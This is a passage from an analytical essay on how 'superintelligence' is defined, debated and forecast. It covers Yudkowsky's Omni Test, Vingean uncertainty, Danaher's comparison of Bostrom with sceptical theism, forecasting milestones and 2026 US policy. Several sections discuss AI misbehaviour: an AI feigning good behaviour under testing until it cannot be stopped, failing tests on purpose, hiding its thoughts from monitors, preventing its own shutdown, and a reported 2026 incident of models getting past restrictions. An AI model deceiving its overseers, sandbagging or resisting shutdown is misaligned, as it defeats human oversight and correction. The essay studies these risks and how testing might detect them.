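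Some of the limits Amodei lists also don't apply to every machine. In an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, he said that an AI that didn't have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. He aims to build systems that improve human society, which can change only so fast if the changes are to be humane. A machine that ignored the law wouldn't wait for regulators to approve a drug, although it would still have to wait for cells to grow. His list is therefore a better guide to how fast a helpful AI could cure diseases than to how fast a hostile AI could spread new ones.

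### Whether Amodei believes in superintelligence

In the same interview, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such work than 100 million geniuses. Some people who worry about AI conclude that he doesn't believe in superintelligence. In their view, believing in it means expecting intelligence far beyond the human level to bring enormous additional power, enough to develop molecular machinery within a few years or collect most of the sun's energy.

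Others reply that Amodei's best-known phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", already describes a superintelligence. They are right on Bostrom's definition, because millions of systems that each matched the best human experts and worked faster than any of them would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain. Amodei and his critics disagree about what such a system could accomplish, and perhaps about how much more could be gained by building more capable ones.

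The critics have found a real disagreement but describe it badly. If vast power is part of the meaning of "superintelligence", then a superintelligence is vastly powerful by definition. Amodei could then say he expects machines far more intelligent than any person but no superintelligence, and nobody would learn anything about what those machines could do.

### Powers that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They treat intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and they expect a superintelligence to be so much better at both that humanity would lose any conflict with it. They don't claim to know how it would win. Someone playing a leading chess program can safely predict that it will win but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Similarly, Aztecs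 who watched the first Spanish ships arrive could not have guessed that the strangers had weapons that killed at a distance with a loud noise.

Yudkowsky had earlier looked for evidence about how much additional intelligence helps. In *New report*, a forum post introducing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he points out that the brains of human ancestors kept getting bigger. Because brains use a lot of energy, he infers that additional brain tissue was bringing increasing benefits, presumably because its wiring was also improving. This is evidence that intelligence didn't run into diminishing returns on the way to the human level. But evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which aren't the same as power over the world, and the trend could end anywhere above that level.

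The argument from chess is a good answer to people who demand a detailed account of how a machine would defeat them, but it works only where a win is possible. Even the best chess program in the world can't checkmate anyone if it has only a king left. Before concluding that a superintelligence would win, we need to know roughly what it starts with, including its access to computers, money and people who will help it.

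The Aztec example also supports Vinding's argument and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. The Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They won with technology that their societies had accumulated over centuries, and with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. But the example also shows that a small group can defeat a large one by means its opponents don't foresee. A machine that could invent in months what took Europe centuries would be in a similar position to the Spanish, but that speed again depends on how much of the work it could do by thinking.

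Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require an omnipotent machine, since a machine could defeat humanity and still be unable to send a signal faster than light. But a forecaster who answers every obstacle with "it would find a way" has assumed unlimited power without saying so. People can't list all the methods a superintelligence might use, but they often know what any method would require. For example, if any method of making a weapon takes at least a certain amount of energy, a machine that can't obtain that much can't make the weapon.

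### Programming and persuasion

Programming is a good place to look for the effect of bottlenecks because AI does so much of it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but that its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and seemed modest.

That judgement may be out of date, but the reasoning in the drug example shows how AI could be excellent at coding and still have a modest effect. Suppose writing code takes up a third of the work on a piece of software, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes. If AI lets developers write code three times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, they will finish only about 29% more software in a year. AI systems that could also choose projects and test them might speed up some of the remaining work.

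It is hard to test how much power skill at persuasion would bring. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* reports tests of how well language models could persuade people. In some of the tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they were asked to make a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people give up nothing by saying they believe a claim, and that they often give to charity willingly. Someone who gives ten pounds to a stranger's charity might still refuse to unlock a secure laboratory for that stranger.

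But if an AI turned out to be three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity, that would seriously undermine the view that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, as well as Barak and Edelman's doubts about social manipulation. It wouldn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests.

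"Three times as effective" can also describe a modest power. If canvassers got donations from three people in every hundred, a machine three times as effective would get them from nine, and ninety-one would still refuse. The machine could still raise a great deal of money or decide a close election, because it can talk to millions of people at once. Its advantage would be much less useful if it needed the consent of one particular guard, unless it could keep trying or find another guard.

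## Reasoning about a mind assumed to have no limits

Some writers assume for the sake of argument that a machine has no limits, without believing that anyone could build one. An engineer might similarly check a bridge by assuming that every lorry in the county is on it at once, without having to show that this will ever happen. But such a load is at least possible, whereas omniscience and omnipotence may be contradictory, so it is less clear what anyone can learn by assuming them.

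### The Omni Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can directly bring about any outcome. A design passes the Omni Test if the system would still do what its designers intended, or at least fail without causing a catastrophe. If it would do something destructive, Yudkowsky thinks the designers should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the system will never have such power.

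He gives an example from rocketry. Suppose NASA's engineers discovered that a certain alignment of four planets would crash their software and blow up a rocket's engines. They would conclude that the software mishandled some general kind of case, and they would fix it even if the next such alignment was a century away.

The test is meant to find safety plans that depend on guesses about what a system can't know or do. For example, programmers might plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and pause it if they see one, which assumes they will have time to react. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that detects its own new abilities and pauses until someone approves them, so that the speed of the gains doesn't matter. Similarly, a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of, but a system that may take only approved kinds of action will leave unfamiliar options alone. Yudkowsky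 grants that perhaps no design could use unlimited power safely, but a system could still detect that something strange had happened and shut itself down.

Yudkowsky doesn't object to physical barriers, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but he wants them only as a second line of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more heavily on external restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which models got past such restrictions, which supports Yudkowsky on this point.

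The test is harder to apply to a finished system than to a safety plan. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that in some sense wants to hurt them and lacks only the knowledge and power to do it. But developers don't write a modern AI model's aims line by line. They train the model and then study how it behaves, and they can't make it omnipotent to see what it would do.

### The unlimited eavesdropper

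Cryptographers also assume, in some proofs, that an eavesdropper has unlimited computing power. The simplest example is the one-time pad. Suppose Ann wants to send Ben the digit 7, and they have already agreed on a random secret digit, 5. Ann adds the two and sends only the last digit of the total, 2. Ben knows the secret digit, so he can recover the 7. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing about the message, however much computing power she has, because every possible message from 0 to 9 fits exactly one secret digit, and all the secret digits were equally likely.

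Unlike people who use RSA, which a fast enough computer could break, Ann and Ben therefore don't have to guess how powerful the eavesdropper's computer is.

However, the eavesdropper in the proof has unlimited computing power but isn't omniscient. If she knew the secret digit, she could read the message as easily as Ben. The Omni Test assumes no limits on computation or knowledge, so a design that depends on keeping a password from the system will fail it.

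The one-time pad is also inconvenient, because Ann and Ben need a fresh secret digit for every digit they send. This is one reason why most encryption offers a weaker guarantee. A design that passes the Omni Test might be similarly inconvenient, because an AI that stopped for approval whenever it gained an ability would get less done.

### Testing against an impossible power

Carrico doubts that incoherent attributes can guide any inquiry, and the Omni Test seems to be a case where his doubt matters. Plato imagined a ring that made its wearer invisible, to ask whether people would behave justly if nobody could catch them. No such ring exists, but we can describe what its wearer could do. We can't do this for a machine that makes a stone too heavy for it to lift and then lifts the stone. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a test that began with one would show that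 every design was both safe and dangerous.

Yudkowsky wants a system to stay harmless "no matter what new capability or knowledge is gained". Designers can consider this case by case, asking whether the system would still be safe with each combination of facts it could consistently know and powers it could consistently have. This doesn't require a set of all truths or a single machine with every power, so Grim's argument and the paradox of the stone don't apply.

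The case-by-case version is also a better test, because an omnipotent machine could be safer than a merely powerful one. An omnipotent machine asked to cure a disease could make the disease disappear directly, so it would have no reason to interfere with anybody. A machine with great but limited power might take over hospitals to run experiments and prevent people from switching it off before it had finished. Designers who considered only unlimited power could therefore approve a machine that would be dangerous at a level of power someone might actually build.

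### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, uses Vinge's name for the position of someone reasoning about a more intelligent agent. That person can be confident about the result of the agent's actions without being able to predict the actions, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the chess program.

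The article explains how this is possible with an invented opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, a human player estimates the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

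Suppose that on each of 40 turns she gives an 80% probability to the move she thinks most likely, and that her estimates are accurate. Each program will play a different move about eight times. Deep Blue usually does so because it has found a better move than she could see, whereas RandomBlue does so by chance and usually chooses a worse one. A surprising move should therefore make her less hopeful against Deep Blue and more hopeful against RandomBlue.

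*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a more ordinary example. A visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport, because he knows that his friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads. One commenter on the post finds this unremarkable and compares it to a thermostat. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but a thermostat set to 20°C will keep the room at about that temperature.

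Another commenter objects that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity is not intelligent. A third points out that someone who knew the chances of every bounce could work out that the ball would reach the bottom. Knowing the chances of each of Garry Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he would win, as the example of RandomBlue shows, because one also has to know that he is trying to win.

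The moves are predictable in principle. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. In a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, people know the best moves and can easily predict a perfect player.

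To predict that a player will win, we need to know what counts as winning, whether a win is possible from the starting position, and how the player has done in similar contests. In chess, we can know all three. Kasparov, for example, had beaten most of the world's best players, always from the same starting position and under the same rules.

The world as a whole provides much less. It has no rulebook that lists the moves, and even in a chess match a player can do things the rules don't list, such as bribe the referee. A more intelligent player may have more ways to win there, but a record of winning at chess is weak evidence of skill at bribery. Records can mislead even when the game changes only slightly. Programs trained specially to play without a queen have beaten many strong players, at least when both sides have to move quickly, although ratings from ordinary games would lead us to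 expect a grandmaster to beat even a top program easily under that handicap.

Not knowing a machine's goal is a less serious problem. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could infer that its builders wanted to carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might expect an AI to seek energy and money because they help with most goals, but we can't infer from this whether it would succeed in getting them.

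We have records of how AI systems perform in smaller real-world contests. They have written a great many programs and entered several forecasting tournaments, so we can predict that a good one will find a fault in some software without knowing which fault. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain. Predicting the winner of such a contest requires assuming that success in the smaller contests would carry over to it, which may be true, but the chess example doesn't show it.

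### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

If people can't follow a superintelligence's plans, they may also be unable to tell whether its good behaviour is sincere. Danaher (2015) argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that Bostrom's treatment of this problem resembles a defence of belief in God.

One version of the problem of evil begins with suffering that seems pointless, such as William Rowe's example of a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. Rowe argued that the suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem necessary" to "probably isn't", because they think people know too few of the possible goods, and too little about how they are connected, to expect to see God's reasons.

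Critics of Bostrom's warnings suggest keeping an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly AI might realise it was being tested and behave well only until people could no longer stop it, which he calls a treacherous turn. It could also fail difficult tests on purpose to seem less capable. It might let its makers destroy it if it predicted that they would build a similar AI with the same kind of goals.

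Danaher admits the comparison isn't exact. God's knowledge and power are supposed to be unlimited. Also, sceptical theists explain away events that look bad, whereas Bostrom explains away behaviour that looks good. But both argue that people understand too little to infer a far superior mind's aims from what they observe. Danaher says he wants to strengthen the argument of people who fear AI by removing its faults, and he doesn't mean to ridicule them.

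The theist's scepticism seems to have an unacceptable consequence. Suppose a woman walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If she thinks any suffering may serve a good beyond her understanding, she can't be confident that she ought to free the child.

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn also has a practical drawback, though a narrower one. It would lead people to approach all dealings with AI with "a deep and, arguably, paralysing suspicion". If an AI can hide its abilities, a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher's examples are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz, which for all anyone knows could be hiding dangerous abilities. An AI's benefits wouldn't reassure people either, because an AI that helps them now might still harm them in the long run.

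Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. If the suspicion is absurd, like refusing to expect a sunrise because earlier sunrises don't prove that there will be another, Bostrom should revise his argument and engineers can go on relying on careful tests. If the suspicion is justified, Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher thinks we need to settle how plausible a scenario must be before anyone has to take it seriously.

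The comparison with the sunrise is unfair to Bostrom, because the sun has no reason to mislead anyone. A job applicant on a trial day has a good reason to work unusually hard, so an employer can discount what she sees that day without doubting everything she has ever observed.

The best reply to Bostrom is that people can test an AI for deception but can't test God's reasons. Developers can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which a believer can't do with the forest fire. They can also give the model what looks like an unobserved chance to misbehave, and they can examine its internal workings. Danaher himself points to a difference that favours suspicion of AI. If God made everything, then everything is some evidence of his intentions, but people would see an AI only in an artificial environment. That is a good reason to test it in more realistic settings.

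Bostrom expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to suspect that people are monitoring its thoughts and to disguise those thoughts. But he allows that there might be a brief moment between its first idea of deceiving people and its success in hiding that idea. Developers might also have more than one chance to catch the deception, because any earlier, weaker models with the same tendency would probably be worse at concealing it.

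### When a limit case is a good guide

Scientists often treat something as infinite when they know it is finite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*, they treat the ocean as infinitely deep to explain how waves move, and a boiling kettle as containing infinitely many molecules. Norton explains in *Infinite Idealizations* that this can work because some properties of a system settle to stable values once it has very many parts, so the value for infinitely many parts is close to the real one.

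Two examples from geometry show when this method is safe. If someone draws a regular polygon with its corners on a circle and keeps adding sides, its perimeter approaches the circle's circumference. With 96 sides, it is already within about 0.02%. Now suppose someone draws a staircase from one corner of a one-metre square to the opposite corner and keeps making the steps smaller. The staircase gets closer to the diagonal, which is about 1.41 metres long, but the total length of the steps is always exactly 2 metres. The diagonal's length is therefore a bad estimate of the staircase's length, however small the steps are.

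A limit case is therefore legitimate when the conclusion also holds near the limit, and misleading when it holds only at the limit.

Anyone who reasons about a mind without limits also has to define the ideal it is supposed to reach. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the use of unlimited computing power in theoretical work, imagines a philosopher who says that an ideal chess program would judge every move by its "ideal goodness". A programmer who tried to write that program would not know how to calculate the goodness of a move. "A superintelligence would know the best thing to do" has the same fault unless the speaker can say what makes one thing better than another.

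An argument about chess meets both requirements. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess move doesn't follow necessarily from the position the way each step in a calculation follows from the last. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer could finish this search, since there are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. But Shannon's conclusion that a mechanical procedure can choose good moves doesn't depend on finishing it. A program that looks a few moves ahead and counts the remaining pieces plays sensibly, and it generally improves as it looks further. Shannon's limit case answered Poe, but it gave no way to predict that a computer would take another 47 years to beat the world champion.

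The claim that no amount of good behaviour is evidence of an AI's good intentions fails the requirement. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, a safe one never misbehaves, and a deceptive one has a fixed chance of misbehaving in each test. The table shows how likely the AI is to be deceptive after passing every test.

| Chance that a deceptive AI slips in each test | Chance that it is deceptive after 100 passes | Chance that it is deceptive after 10,000 passes |
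|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.001% | Almost 50% | 47.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last row, where the deceiver is perfect, is the only one in which good behaviour is no evidence of honesty. If a deceptive AI can ever slip, every test an AI passes is some evidence that it is honest, and enough passed tests will be convincing.

A more modest version of Bostrom's worry still holds. If a deceptive AI slips only once in 100,000 tests, seeing it pass ten thousand is hardly better than not testing it at all. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. An AI that could recognise every test by the same clue would behave well in all of them, and more tests of that kind would add no evidence. Testers therefore need to know how often a deceptive AI would give itself away, which they can investigate by training models to deceive and seeing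 how many they catch.

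## How forecasters, companies and governments define superintelligence

We can test the claim that "superintelligence" is indeterminate by asking, for each definition people use, what someone would have to observe to know that a machine had met it.

### Researchers' thresholds

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris ranked AI systems by the share of people they outperform. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the ranking in a table, which runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman AI), where a system outperforms 100% of humans. The chess program Stockfish is at Level 5 for a single task. A system at Level 5 across a wide range of tasks would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the table lists as "not yet achieved".

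Observers can test this definition by picking a task, finding the best person at it and holding a contest. But a percentile, like dominance, doesn't measure how far ahead the winner is, so the definition omits Bostrom's requirement that superintelligence "greatly" exceed human performance.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to put a margin back in. It sorts tasks into families and requires a superintelligence to beat a group of human experts in every family by a statistical margin:

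m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_A and q_H are the average scores of the machine and the experts, s is the standard deviation of their score differences across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. The paper suggests that m should be at least 2, a value that chance alone would rarely produce. The machine must also keep improving itself at an increasing rate.

The formula measures how sure we can be that the machine is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is, so m grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the machine averages 71, the experts average 70, and s is 10. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the machine fails. With 400 similar tasks, m is 2 and the machine passes, although it is no better than before.

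*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory to define superhuman AGI without specifying how far it must surpass humans. The system must outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never be outperformed in any other. Experts must also judge that its strategy is never below average, a condition the paper acknowledges is partly subjective. A single defeat would disprove a claim that a system meets this definition, but no number of games could prove it, because there is always another game to try.

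The "bare baseline" for superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is a large number of well-coordinated machines, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. People could recognise such a system if they saw it, which makes the baseline much more useful than the essay's description of superintelligence as "by definition unpredictable by us". Unpredictability can't serve as a test, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too.

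### How definitions move the dates

The superhuman coder, an early milestone in the scenario *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has one of the most exact definitions in any well-known forecast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines it as a system that lets a company run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would need 3,000 agents, each finishing in a day what takes the best engineer a month.

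The later milestones are less exact. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes Kokotajlo writing four of them on a whiteboard: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027, a superintelligent AI researcher by early 2028, and ASI soon afterwards, "at which point all bets are off".

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since defined ASI in its December 2025 forecasting model as an AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This has a clear meaning in chess. If the median professional has a rating of 2,500 and the best player has 2,850, the ASI needs 3,550. Diplomacy and history have no such ratings, so "twice as much" has no clear meaning there.

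In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for another milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo changed the date in response to about three months of new evidence, while the definition stayed the same.

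Changing the definition can move a date much further.

| Milestone | What a system must do | Median forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a short list of tests, including a mathematics exam for college applicants and a conversation in which it passes for human | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a harder list, which includes assembling a complicated model car | October 2032 |
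| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

All three milestones are called general AI, but their forecast dates span more than 20 years. Part of the difference must come from who made the forecasts, since the institute surveyed a panel of experts and anyone can join Metaculus. It is fairer to compare the two Metaculus questions with each other. Each had between 1,800 and 2,000 forecasters in July 2026, and the forecast date was about four years later for the question with the harder list of tests.

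The Forecasting Research Institute's question also has an unusual criterion, explained in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts were forecasting when most of their own panel would agree that AGI exists. Such agreement is easy to observe, but it could come too early or too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the institute, found that most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Some of that disagreement may be about what the leaders meant.

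Metaculus also has a question about superintelligence itself. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long it would take to get from weakly general AI to a machine that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. These tasks include playing professional football and performing brain surgery, though the machine may design other machines to do them. In November 2024 the median answer was 42.2 months, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from one year to nearly twelve years. By October 2025 the median had fallen to 32.6 months, and the median for a "superintelligent oracle" was 22.4 months.

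Adding 32.6 months to August 2028 gives May 2031, which is 17 months before the date for the first general AI system. By these forecasts, a machine that can do everything people do would arrive before one that can pass a few tests and build a model car. Medians can't strictly be added this way, the figures were taken nine months apart, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question. But the result suggests that some forecasters respond more to the word in the title than to the criteria below it.

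*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) would reduce the interval between AGI and superintelligence to zero. It argues that humans are not fully general, so a fully general system would already have every form of superintelligence that Bostrom describes. A sudden leap past the human level would then follow "from definitions". That leap is only verbal, because the definitions don't change how long a machine takes to get from average human ability to far beyond the best humans.

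### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

A definition can seem clear until a machine comes close to meeting it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, publishes tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. In January 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* described the first test as unsolved. By 2026 the best models scored about 98% on it. In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but no leading model scored above 1%.

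Six months later, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% on a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context (the material it has available as it works). OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation used the lower score for comparisons with other models and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

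This did not change Chollet's criterion for AGI. In December 2024, when an OpenAI model did well on the first test, he wrote that passing it would not amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when people could no longer devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this criterion, one such task is enough to show that a system isn't AGI. Failure to find one is weaker evidence that the system is AGI, because people may not have looked hard enough.

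The gap between the scores also raises the question of what system was tested. Bennett's point about software applies here, since a model can do nothing without a program to run it. If the system includes OpenAI's harness, its score is 99.9%, much as a person's exam result includes what she worked out on scrap paper. Including the harness and leaving it out are both defensible, but under a definition that doesn't specify the system, the score can vary by 37 percentage points.

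### What companies mean by the word

OpenAI's best-known threshold is for AGI, which its charter defines by "economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a stricter test, under which OpenAI reaches AGI when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is easier to check than general intelligence, but a mediocre product might pass if it had no competitors, and a brilliant one would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

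OpenAI has described superintelligence without giving a test for it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever imagined systems that exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This sets a threshold, since one could compare a system's output with a corporation's, but it is too imprecise to settle a dispute about whether a system has reached it.

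Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but didn't say how anyone would know when it was finished. The founders use the word for something they aspire to build, and investors have to trust them to recognise it.

Meta uses "superintelligence" to describe a product. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that knows its users deeply and helps them with their own goals, perhaps through a pair of glasses. It would differ from an ordinary assistant in how well it serves one person. Someone could be delighted with it even if it was worse than a good lawyer at law and a good doctor at medicine.

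Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman wrote in November 2025 of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He prefers systems with limits and particular purposes, and his main example is medical diagnosis. A machine that far surpassed doctors at diagnosis but did nothing else would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Suleyman's term also depends on whom the system serves, so an equally capable machine that served nobody would not qualify as humanist superintelligence. Microsoft's usage is easy to test one domain at a time, but if Microsoft announced "medical superintelligence", that would not be evidence that the forecast in *AI 2027* was coming true.

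### Appeals and bills

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to Bostrom's and leaves the same borderline cases unclear, but a machine that easily beat every expert in every science, profession and game would clearly meet it.

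US legislators have drawn the line much lower. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers two kinds of system:

- AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that people could easily modify to have them
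- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

Because of the words "match" and "a broad range", a system at the level of the median person would probably be a superintelligence under this wording. Genewein and colleagues call such a system AGI and distinguish it from superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is far more demanding, since it requires a system to beat leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A prosecutor could therefore argue that someone had already built a superintelligence while the institute's experts said that AGI was decades away.

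News reports have blurred the difference. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the first kind as AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, and MeriTalk writes of systems that "surpass human intelligence". Those descriptions leave out a machine exactly as good as people, which would be illegal under the sponsors' own description.

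The part about disempowerment defines superintelligence by power. A machine could qualify with only a few dangerous skills, such as hacking and designing viruses. A clever system with no means of harming anyone would qualify only if it met the first part of the definition. Nobody could safely observe an actual disempowerment, so inspectors would have to rely on simulations and tests of the separate skills. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, includes both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation in its definition of artificial superintelligence, according to the summary on Congress Docket.

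Both bills also set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which anyone with the company's records could check. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. S. 2938 sets its threshold for advanced systems ten times higher. Neither number measures intelligence, since a wasteful developer can use an enormous amount of computation to train a poor model. But unlike a performance test, a computation threshold can be applied before a system exists.

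The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence among ideas with some bipartisan support, but warns that divided government makes any law uncertain. Legislators who reintroduce the ban will have another chance to choose between "match" and "surpass".

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

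The US government now uses the word without a capability threshold. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), points out that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so a program that recommends films counts as super intelligence.

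This definition is determinate and very easy to meet, but it no longer separates superintelligence from ordinary AI. The White House's reason for the new name sounds like a claim about ability. Its statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, said that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". That might justify a new name for those systems, but not for the film recommender. Trump originally objected to the word "artificial". Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* quotes him as saying that he didn't like "anything that's artificial".

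Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. On 28 November, when that period ended, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, and praised the commission's chairman for liking "ACCURACY in language". *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that the government may choose its employees' official vocabulary but can't impose it on companies or the public. Such a rule would also make company reports less informative, because investors could no longer tell from the term whether a firm was claiming to have surpassed human experts or only to have automated routine work such as invoicing.

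Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement on controls for "frontier models", the most advanced systems companies are training now. A company keeps its promise if it has an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee, so people can judge compliance without defining superintelligence or deciding how intelligent the company's models are.

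After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, US officials announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, while the Chinese statement called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under the order's definition, the two names mean the same thing. The difference would matter only if the governments agreed to restrict superintelligence, because negotiators would then need to know whether the restriction covered every AI system or only machines that don't yet exist.

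### "God-like AI"

Some writers use openly theological language. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards became head of the UK government's AI taskforce, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay in the *Financial Times*. He thought "AGI" didn't convey how enormous the change would be. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it.

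Most of Hogarth's argument for slowing down would still hold if "God-like" were replaced with "much more capable than people". His evidence includes a hundred-million-fold increase over ten years in the computation used to train AI models, and he worried that far more people were making AI powerful than were making it safe. Neither point requires a machine that knows everything. His definition also allows for a machine that makes mistakes and is bound by physical laws, so Carrico's paradoxes don't apply to it.

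Hogarth's definition includes power as well as ability, because it requires a system that "can transform the world around it." The growth in computation he cites is much weaker evidence of power than of ability.
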